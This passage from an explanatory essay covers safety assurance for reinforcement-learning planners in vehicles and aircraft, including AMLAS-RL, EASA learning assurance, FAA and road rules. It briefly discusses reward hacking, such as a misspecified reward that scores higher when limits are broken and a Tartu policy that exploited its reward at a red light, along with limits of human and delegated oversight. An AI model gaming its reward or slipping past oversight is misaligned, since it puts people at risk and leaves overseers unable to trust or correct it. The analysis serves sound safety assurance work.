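The third stage changes most. Engineers can check a set of road-sign pictures for gaps before training starts, but they can't inspect a policy's data in advance because the policy produces it by acting. Under AMLAS, engineers check whether the data is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. AMLAS-RL applies the same criteria to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the vehicle's real dynamics (accuracy), cover the places where the vehicle will operate (completeness) and generate inputs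 like those from its real sensors (relevance). The training plan must make the policy explore widely and return to some situations (balance).

The stages don't fully separate the data from the training. The reward function influences which situations the policy explores, so choosing it in stage 4 changes the data that stage 3 was supposed to settle. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work.

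The error log changes to cover the steps leading up to a crash, because the policy's mistake may have begun many steps earlier. A log of the final state might show only that the vehicle was too close to an obstacle to stop.

### The delivery vehicle

The vehicle has two wheels that it drives separately. Its policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle, and outputs a speed for each wheel. There are eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, and the simulator places everything at random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

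In stage 1, the team used knowledge of the task and a structured search for hazards to set three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, these requirements pass through stage 2 unchanged.

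The training plan in stage 3 allows 500 practice runs. Each run ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, collides or has taken 500 steps. That step limit is twice what the energy supply allows, to give the policy more room to explore. The internal test plan has 1,000 trials. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see. It has 500 random trials, 250 trials that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and another 5,000 that the team uses to build a simplified Markov model of the vehicle's behaviour.

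In stage 4, the developers chose a reward function, evidently meant to work like this:

reward at each step = β × (reduction in distance to the goal) − cost

The cost is 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 1, the goal is 3 metres away and later rewards are not discounted. The vehicle then earns 3 points for reaching the goal by any route. Each step in an unsafe zone subtracts 0.1 points, even past the 20-step limit, so a trip with 25 such steps loses 2.5 points and still earns 0.5. The vehicle therefore scores higher by breaking the limit than by standing still.

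The reward has no term for energy either, and energy isn't one of the policy's 48 inputs, so the policy can't behave differently when the supply is nearly gone.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
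| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The developers treated the internal results as a pass and handed the policy over. In the trials that started near the obstacle, the vehicle did not meet the first two requirements, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. They could only describe stage 6 hypothetically. The team would use the log to find the state and action that led to a fault, and might then add a shield, a form of run-time assurance that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

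The results also contain a failure that the paper doesn't discuss. In 32% of the internal trials, the vehicle neither reached the goal nor collided, which means that it ran out of energy after 250 steps. Successful missions ended with 161 units of energy left on average, so they took about 89 steps. The vehicle therefore seems more likely to be getting stuck in certain layouts, like the car that waits forever behind the parked van, than to be moving too slowly.

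### Testing the evidence

With 1,000 trials, the standard error of the 60.2% success rate is:

√(0.602 × 0.398 ÷ 1,000) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points

The true success rate is plausibly between 57% and 63%. A vehicle that succeeded in 59% of missions would have almost a one in four chance of scoring 60.2% or better. The vehicle needed about 626 successes to show with 95% confidence that its rate is at least 60%, but it had 602. If its true rate is 60.2%, engineers would need around 160,000 trials to distinguish it from a vehicle with a rate of exactly 60%. Training a better policy would be easier, since a few hundred trials could confirm a success rate of 65% or more.

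A program called PRISM calculates probabilities exactly from the Markov model, but the model's own numbers come from the 5,000 trials. If the team used simple frequencies, the success rate PRISM calculates must equal the share of those trials that succeeded. The 60.4% is then another test result rather than stronger evidence, unlike the Reluplex proofs for the drone networks, which covered every input in a region. Pooling all 6,500 trials without a special starting position also gives 60.4%, with a standard error of 0.6 points, which still doesn't settle the matter.

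The reported results can't show that the vehicle meets the 20-step requirement, because the requirement applies to each mission and the paper gives only averages. If three quarters of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 48, the average would be 15.75, but a quarter of missions would break the limit. An average of 23.48, however, means that at least one mission exceeded 20 steps. The team could count the missions that exceed the limit, and could do the same in the Markov model by adding a running total of unsafe steps to its states.

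The evidence on collisions is much better. The vehicle collided in 27 of 500 random verification trials. If its true collision rate were at the 10% limit, the chance of 27 or fewer collisions would be less than one in a thousand. The internal figure of 7.56% is odd because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials, but a small error there wouldn't change the conclusion. The 19 collisions in 250 trials near the obstacle are weaker evidence, because a vehicle at the 10% limit would do that well about one time in eight.

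By the same reasoning, the 57.6% success rate near the obstacle doesn't firmly show that the vehicle fails there, since it comes from 250 trials and has a standard error of 3.1 points. But a safety case has to show that the vehicle meets its requirements, so an inconclusive result is enough reason not to accept it. By that standard, the developers should have stopped after their internal tests.

### What a toy example can establish

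The example is a good argument for hiding the verification plan from the developers. The developers' random layouts rarely put the vehicle right beside the obstacle, and the verification team found the clearest violation by starting it there. Engineers could test a driving policy the same way, by starting the vehicle thirty centimetres too close to a cyclist instead of waiting for it to drift there.

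The example can't show that a safety argument built this way would hold for a real vehicle. Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so the hardest claim in stage 3 is true by assumption. The obstacle stays still, and no other traffic responds to the vehicle. The sensors measure the distance to every unsafe zone directly, so the example involves little perception.

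The requirements are also extremely lenient for a road vehicle. A thousand trials are plenty to test a limit of one collision in ten missions, but a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a collision. Imrie and colleagues plan to move to a physical robot, and will then also have to argue that training in simulation carries over to it.

### The semantic gap

The delivery vehicle's designers wanted it to spend fewer than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but they wrote a reward without that limit. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of difference a *semantic gap* between the functions people intend a system to have, which are often implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers use to build it.

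Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes, all present on the street with the parked van. First, the surroundings are too varied to describe completely, and they change as new kinds of vehicle arrive and people get used to driverless cars. Second, the system is complex and has an incomplete picture of what is around it. Third, it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. For example, drivers will cross a solid centre line to get round an obstacle, and other drivers expect it, although it breaks a traffic law. Somebody has to specify when the car may do the same.

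With machine learning, a policy can pick up behaviour that nobody managed to write down, so engineers no longer have to specify it in full. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because engineers must now show that what the system learned matches what they meant, without a full specification to compare it with.

Even a short specification can state the opposite of what was intended. The reward function that Imrie and colleagues printed subtracts costs that are already negative, so hitting the obstacle would earn 10 points. They also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "collided" between two equations. Read literally, one of the properties for the model checker requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. These errors are presumably in the paper and not the software, since the trained vehicle hit the obstacle fairly rarely. They are easy to spot because everyone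 knows what a delivery vehicle should do. Reviewers might repeatedly miss a similar error in a reward with nine terms, like GIGAFLOW's.

Burton and colleagues also examine AI Clinician, a system trained largely by reinforcement learning to advise doctors on sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 states using 48 measurements, then recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers intended it to cure patients, but they specified that it should choose actions that probably lead to higher-scoring states. Because it has only the electronic record, it may recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. The developers couldn't safely test the advice by following it, so they estimated its value from records of what doctors had done. Open-loop tests of driving planners have the same weakness, because nobody observes what would have happened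 if the vehicle had followed the planner's choices.

The remedies in use mostly restrict what the system may do. Engineers can keep a car to mapped streets, forbid overtaking, limit learned components to small, cross-checked tasks, or have the car pull over when the system's confidence is low. A car that never overtakes doesn't need a specification of a good overtake, but it will spend a long time stuck behind other vehicles. Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax such limits gradually as evidence accumulates, and to keep amending the specification after the cars are in service.

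### What "acceptably safe" means

A vehicle could meet its specification exactly and still be too dangerous. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed the top level of a safety case for reinforcement learning systems. Its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which they point out is meaningless until someone defines "acceptably safe", "system" and "environment".

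They had in mind a system that goes on learning in service, so their argument is about change. It has four supporting claims:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can change its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties without introducing new hazards.
- If it can't do that, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is safe.

Bragg and Habli left the evidence for all four claims to later work. The second claim is the hardest to support, because a test result applies to the policy that was tested, and the policy may change afterward. AMLAS-RL's example avoids this problem by verifying one trained policy.

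The last two claims are difficult for any vehicle. Bragg and Habli give the example of a car that should hand over to a human driver but is going too fast to do so safely. It would do better to keep control until it has slowed down, even though it has already detected a reason to give up control.

They also raise a dilemma about safety limits during training. A system that is never allowed to do anything wrong might not learn to recognize danger, and might be stuck with its designers' overcautious idea of safety. Letting it make mistakes in simulation helps, as long as the simulator resembles the world. They also propose that the system could update its own safety case as it learns, though they admit this is highly contentious. An assessor would then have to judge both the vehicle and the safety case it had produced for itself.

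Deciding what risk is acceptable also means deciding who bears it. When the self-driving car squeezes past the cyclist, its passenger saves twenty seconds while the cyclist bears nearly all of the risk. Adding up the expected harms and benefits would not show this imbalance, and Bragg and Habli want a safety case to consider whether the risks and benefits are distributed fairly.

AMLAS-RL doesn't answer these questions. Like AMLAS, it assumes that the thresholds from stage 1, here 60% and 10%, are correct, and leaves the safety case for the whole system to justify them. York has separate guidance for that larger case, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which reached version 1.1 in July 2026.

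### Other safety cases for learned decisions

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) wrote an earlier safety case for a physical model car that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to cross an indoor four-way junction without traffic lights. The car shares the junction with up to three others that drive cautiously or aggressively. It must avoid collisions at least 96% of the time and perform as expected in every situation within its operating environment.

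Sivakumar applied only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, because the policy already existed. The case therefore leaves out the data, learning and verification stages, one of which is the stage that AMLAS-RL had to change most. Its evidence includes four scenarios in which no cars collided. Those alone couldn't support the 96% requirement, because a car that avoided collisions only 80% of the time would get through all four about 41% of the time. Writing the case afterwards is common enough that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises using Goal Structuring Notation to document decisions already made. A case written after training can reveal a gap in the evidence, but it can't influence how the developers train the policy.

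The more recent *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, an end-to-end model that drives in the CARLA simulator and accepts instructions in ordinary language. A passenger's instruction can be dangerous, so the case needs one branch arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions. It needs another arguing that the car accepts safe ones, because otherwise a car that refused every instruction would pass.

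Yu and colleagues analyze nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each, they list what could go wrong if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction, as an ordinary hazard analysis would, and add what should happen when it obeys a safe one. An instruction such as "Overtake the cyclist" may be safe while the oncoming car is far away but dangerous three seconds later, so engineers have to label each instruction together with its situation. Yu and colleagues plan to extend the patterns to ambiguous instructions and ones designed to trick the car, which they don't yet cover.

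Neither case is a complete argument for a learned planner on public roads. Publishing one could expose a system's design to competitors or attackers, as Sivakumar notes, so companies have reason not to. Complete safety cases are also very long. Sivakumar cites one for air traffic control that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents.

A learned planner's safety case would also need frequent revision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a traditional case changes little once engineers have validated a fixed design, whereas developers discover many of an AI system's abilities and faults only after training it. The paper proposes linking the case's claims to live measurements so that new data can update it. For a car, a rise in hard braking near cyclists could reopen the claim that it passes them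 safely. Someone would still have to decide in advance how large a rise would require taking the cars off the road.

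## What aviation and road regulators ask of learned decisions

A regulator must accept an aircraft's safety case before the aircraft can carry passengers. In Europe the regulator is usually EASA, and its concept paper gives the most detailed account of what it may expect from AI. The 2021 issue covered systems that assist people, and the 2024 issue added systems that work alongside them. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that act with little or no human intervention.

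### Why line-by-line approval fails

Approval of aircraft software normally depends on tracing. Engineers write down what the system must do, break this into narrower requirements, and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. An assessor can then check why any line is there. The standard for this is called DO-178C in America and ED-12C in Europe.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the method doesn't fit a trained model. Suppose a requirement forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder aircraft is dead ahead. In a hand-written program, an engineer can point to the lines that enforce it. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has about 13,300 adjustable numbers, and nearly all of them affect every advisory, so no group of them corresponds to the requirement.

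Code coverage, the usual measure of whether software has been tested enough, also doesn't work for neural networks. Testers record how much of the code their tests have run, because a branch that never ran may hide a fault. But a neural network calculates every neuron's output for every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. For an ACAS Xu network, 150 million random simulated encounters missed whole regions where it steers aircraft into collisions, although just one encounter would have achieved full coverage.

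A model can also behave differently on the aircraft's computer than on the one used to train it. Lockheed's dogfighting agent lost some fights it had been winning after a change of graphics processor. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, developers must document any conversion of the model for the aircraft's hardware and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour.

### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the way the model learned. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with inputs it has not met before. In outline, they:

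1. define the operational design domain and the requirements on the model;
2. collect data for training and testing, and check that it is accurate, complete and representative of that domain;
3. train the model, keeping records that let an auditor trace each version back to its data and settings;
4. test the model on independent data and state how far its performance could fall short in use;
5. convert it for the aircraft's computer and test it again as part of the whole system.

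Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor who can't find the rule behind an output can at least check that the system was working under conditions its developers had declared and tested.

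That check is much weaker than a trace to a requirement. In the collision Bak and Tran produced, the networks gave wrong advice even though the slow intruder was flying at an ordinary speed, well within the range they had trained on.

The fourth step involves what EASA calls quantifiable generalisation bounds. A simple one, which follows from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a model tested on n independent cases:

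true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million cases. Even a margin that small allows one error in a thousand, and Christensen and colleagues note that no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour for every input.

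The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the model will meet in service. Pictures of runways can come close to meeting both assumptions if engineers collect them carefully. A planner's decisions usually aren't independent, because each one influences the next. If the 10,000 decisions come from 100 flights, and only the flights are independent, then n is 100 and the margin grows from 1.2 points to 12. Distribution shift can also make the test cases differ from those in service.

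### Applying it to reinforcement learning

EASA's 2024 guidance concentrated on *offline supervised learning*, in which a model trains on labelled examples before it goes into service and then stays fixed. The proposed Issue 03 would require developers to show that their scenarios, as well as their data, are correct, complete and representative. For a policy trained in simulation, scenarios are the natural counterpart of a dataset, much as in the method of Imrie and colleagues.

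In reinforcement learning, an error in the simulator carries over into every training example, so the simulator needs far more scrutiny than a training computer normally gets. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had preferred to minimise reliance on the training environment and to examine the finished, frozen model. That preference is reasonable when the environment only processes data collected elsewhere.

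The reward needs its own review because it partly replaces the written requirements. The Alan Turing Institute's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that earns reward for keeping aircraft apart and near their planned routes, and for avoiding excessive or oscillating instructions. Different weights on these goals produce quite different behaviour. According to the case study, if the weights are wrong for a rare but critical situation, the agent will make the same mistake every time, and explanations of single decisions may not reveal it. An assessor would have to examine both the weights and the agent's behaviour in rare situations where the goals conflict.

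Checking what a policy explored during training serves the same purpose as checking a dataset for gaps. A simulator may be able to generate thunderstorms, but a policy that learned early to avoid the area where they form will have had little practice in them. A record of the situations the policy met, and how often, is therefore better evidence of what it practiced than a list of available scenarios.

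Finally, verification has to run in closed loop and measure something other than the training reward, which the Tartu policy had learned to exploit. These points follow from applying EASA's general criteria to policies like those in the earlier cases, and the industry hasn't yet agreed on the details. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group writing Europe's side of a joint standard on aviation AI doesn't expect to publish its analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning until 30 June 2027.

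### Systems that act without a human

EASA classifies AI by how the system and a person divide the work. The aircraft cases fit its classes roughly as follows, although EASA doesn't regulate military flying and the examples are only illustrations.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded flight data |
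| 1 | AI supports a person, who decides | Advising a pilot to climb |
| 2 | AI acts under a person's oversight | Flying a jet with a pilot ready to take over |
| 3 | AI acts with limited or no human intervention in real time | Turning an unwatched drone away from an intruder |

The same network is at Level 1 if it advises a pilot to turn and at Level 3 if it turns a drone by itself. A separate scale of *development assurance levels* describes how much harm a failure could do, from A, where it could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The two scales together determine how much evidence EASA wants.

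Proposed Issue 03 splits Level 3 in two. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a person at Level 3A watches from a distance and steps in when the system alerts them, while Level 3B involves no person at all. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so EASA proposes two substitutes for a pilot in the cockpit. Under *remote oversight*, a person responds to alerts, and under *delegated oversight*, an independent system stands in for the human overseer.

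Remote oversight works only if the system can detect when it needs help. The ACAS Xu networks would have raised no alert during the tail chase, because their scores didn't indicate that the turn was a mistake. Delegated oversight resembles the run-time assurance on the X-62A, which couldn't determine whether a manoeuvre served the mission. An overseer able to determine this would probably need learned components, which someone would also have to assure.

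Another proposal could make approval easier by lowering the required assurance level one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. A collision-avoidance network that prevents far more collisions than it causes might benefit, though people aboard an aircraft it endangers would presumably give its mistakes more weight than a regulator considering the total number of collisions.

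### Legal standing and the consultation

None of this is binding. EASA wrote in the 2024 issue that the concept paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and the 2026 proposal has the same status. The concept paper still has practical force because EASA can write the paper's objectives into the conditions it sets for a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had done this for several companies by 2025.

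EASA accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026. In early December, its consultation page still had only the proposed issue, so there was no final text yet.

The binding rules are less developed on learned decisions than the concept paper. EASA proposed a first set in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A company seeking approval for an aircraft flown by a reinforcement-learning policy therefore has only a draft to work from.

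### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA (2024) released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. The FAA plans to learn from individual applications and use existing rules wherever they are adequate, whereas EASA tries to write general guidance first. The roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Early approvals will be for learned AI, which excludes the self-updating systems that Bragg and Habli had in mind, but not a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen.

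The roadmap also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

When existing rules don't fit a new design, the FAA and the applicant agree on how the applicant will show compliance and record this in an *issue paper*. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Like the ACAS Xu networks, the function uses a compact neural network in place of a more demanding calculation. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a method of compliance that can apply to several kinds of equipment.

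This shows a neural network that recommends actions can get through the American process. But Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The function is at assurance level D, the second lowest. The pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, and a bad recommendation would normally waste some fuel. Cofer, who co-wrote the paper, works for Collins, and the account contains no test results that outsiders could assess.

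The FAA has told industry which properties of a trained model it cares about, including how closely the output matches the expected output, the expected error, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covers the whole range of valid inputs. Most of these suit a network like the one from Collins, where a slower calculation supplies the right answer.

They are harder to apply to a planner that has several acceptable choices and may properly switch from overtaking to waiting when a cyclist's position changes slightly. The FAA also describes a model's output within its operational design domain as *intended* behaviour and its output elsewhere as *unintended*. By that definition, the turn that took a drone into a slow intruder would count as intended.

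### A joint standard that leaves out reinforcement learning

American and European aviation regulators usually accept the same technical standards, so manufacturers don't have to prove everything twice. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering body, has been working on AI since 2019. Its planned standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

The first issue of *ARP6983 / ED-324* covers only offline supervised learning for functions at assurance level C or below, according to slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee (2025). A second issue is to cover more methods, including reinforcement learning.

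This scope depends partly on how a planner was trained, so it separates planners that might look alike in use. The training method of the ACAS Xu networks would qualify because they learned to reproduce a table, which is supervised learning. So would that of a policy trained to imitate pilots. Lockheed's dogfighting agent would not qualify, because it learned by trial and error. The standard also excludes functions whose failure could be severe enough to put them at level A or B, so it would exclude the ACAS Xu networks if their collision-avoidance function were at either level.

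The standard is unpublished. A first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments in 2025, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the group's next meeting is on 7 December.

EASA worries that the draft standard will be finished too late for its rulemaking. The FAA has a more fundamental objection. It thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model they deliver. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, warn that without a common process, companies would have to certify the same system twice and might give up on the technology.

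### What a human overseer has to understand

Regulators rely heavily on people to catch what the evidence misses. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA accepts less human control than that, but says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a workable way to override the system, and information early enough to act on it. EASA therefore distinguishes the explanation an engineer needs from the one a pilot or controller needs during operations.

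The Turing Institute's case study is part of Project Bluebird, which the institute runs with the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that manages en route air traffic over Britain. The project drew on more than 20 million flights to build a simulation of the airspace handled by the London Area Control Centre, and trained an agent there by reinforcement learning. The case study describes a hypothetical trial in which the agent recommends turns and changes of altitude to a human controller, who can accept, change or reject them and passes the instructions to pilots by radio. The agent and the systems around it remain in simulation.

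To judge a recommendation, the controller has to understand why the agent chose this aircraft, this moment and this size of turn. The time available depends on the geometry. In an invented example, two airliners at the same altitude are flying straight at each other at 480 knots each and must stay 5 nautical miles apart. The agent recommends turning one of them 30 degrees when they are 40 miles apart.

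1. The aircraft close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute.
2. After the turn, they will pass each other at about 0.26 times the distance between them when it took effect. To keep 5 miles apart, they need to be at least 19.3 miles apart at that moment.
3. They close from 40 miles to 19.3 in about 78 seconds.
4. If the radio call and the pilot's reply take 10 seconds, and the pilot and aircraft take another 20 to complete the turn, the controller has 48 seconds to decide.

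That is enough to check one recommendation, though probably not to read a long explanation while handling a dozen other flights. If the agent makes its recommendation at 25 miles, only 21 seconds remain. The radio call and the turn alone take 30, so the controller would need to order a sharper turn or a change of altitude immediately. In this example, the human safeguard depends as much on how early the agent makes its recommendation as on how well it explains it.

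The case study suggests showing the controller the output of the agent's critic, the second network that estimates future reward. A sudden drop could warn that the situation is getting worse. But the critic learned from the same reward as the agent, so if that reward penalizes a rare danger too lightly, the critic will also rate the dangerous situation too highly, and the warning would fail when the controller needs it most. Old or missing radar data could also cause errors in both networks without any visible sign.

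Long experience in aviation also shows that people who mostly watch a system gradually lose track of what is happening. An agent that is nearly always right makes this worse, because the controller has fewer reasons to look closely. Explanations might keep the controller engaged, but reading them takes attention away from monitoring. Researchers could measure the problem by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and recording how many the controllers catch and how quickly.

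No explanation could help with some decisions, such as a wrong turn by the X-62A at close range or a Tesla stopping at a red light and then setting off. More time doesn't guarantee a better answer either, as the remote assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin showed.

### How road rules divide the question

Road regulators have mostly assessed what the vehicle does, or the developer's argument that it is safe, without asking whether its planner is learned.

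The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 requires a manufacturer to present a safety case. Authorities examine it, audit the company's system for managing safety and test the vehicle. The manufacturer also has to monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems. These requirements let authorities see some of the development process, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a way to train a planner.

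UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists subjects that a vehicle's safety case must address, including machine learning where the vehicle uses it. It also calls for an independent assessment. It does not require the vehicle to pass a driving test. A developer may argue for any design but must address the listed subjects with evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, from the International Organization for Standardization, gives the most detail on how developers build a learned component. It covers requirements, training data, design, testing and in-service monitoring for AI in road vehicles, making it the closest equivalent to learning assurance in aviation. It is a voluntary specification, not a law.

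American federal regulators judge learned planners mainly by their results. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA doesn't license a planner before it goes on the road. It collects crash reports, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls, as the robotaxi cases showed. States such as California decide where driverless cars may operate.

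| Rule | Does it test driving behaviour? | Does it examine a safety case? | Does it ask how the planner was built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Yes, before approval and through monitoring in service | Yes | Partly, through the safety case and company audit |
| UL 4600 | No set test, but the case needs test evidence | Yes, this is its main purpose | Where the safety case depends on it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | It calls for tests of the AI component | It calls for a safety argument about that component | Yes, this is its main purpose |
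| US federal policy | Mostly after the vehicle is in use | Not as a general condition of sale | Only if an investigation leads there |

### Judging the result or the process

One argument for judging results is that it treats different designs equally. A car that leaves a cyclist too little room is just as dangerous whether it used a neural network or a hand-written rule. Waymo's school bus fault might have come from either, and a regulator who examined only learned components could have missed it. Rules about results also stay useful longer. The joint aviation committee has spent seven years on a standard that still excludes reinforcement learning, while methods of training planners have changed several times.

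Good procedure also doesn't guarantee a good policy. A team can document every dataset, review its reward and keep perfect records, and still produce a network that turns a drone into the path of another aircraft. The FAA's objection to the draft standard is sound to the extent that somebody has to test the model that will fly.

But results come too late when failures are rare and severe. For large airliners, regulators want a catastrophic system failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from experience alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the formula used earlier for Waymo's fatal crashes. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years. Aviation regulators examine the process largely because they cannot practically measure the result. Road regulators have more to measure, since cars crash more often and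 a large fleet covers millions of miles a week, but even Waymo's record is still too short to establish its rate of fatal crashes.

Examining the process can also reveal a fault before it appears on the road. An assessor who read the Tartu reward might have asked what happens if a car drives around the red-light line, whereas a road test might never include a junction where that detour was possible. A record of the data and the reward also makes it easier to work out, after a failure, whether other vehicles are likely to repeat it.

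The strongest objection to relying on process is that the regulator may not know what to look for. The rules for ordinary aircraft software draw on decades of accidents and inspections, but few people have ever assessed a reward function for a machine that carries passengers. EASA's proposal allows for this by letting a system run in *shadow operations*, where engineers collect data on its decisions but nobody carries them out. Because the decisions don't affect the flight, this open-loop test can't show where they would have taken the aircraft.
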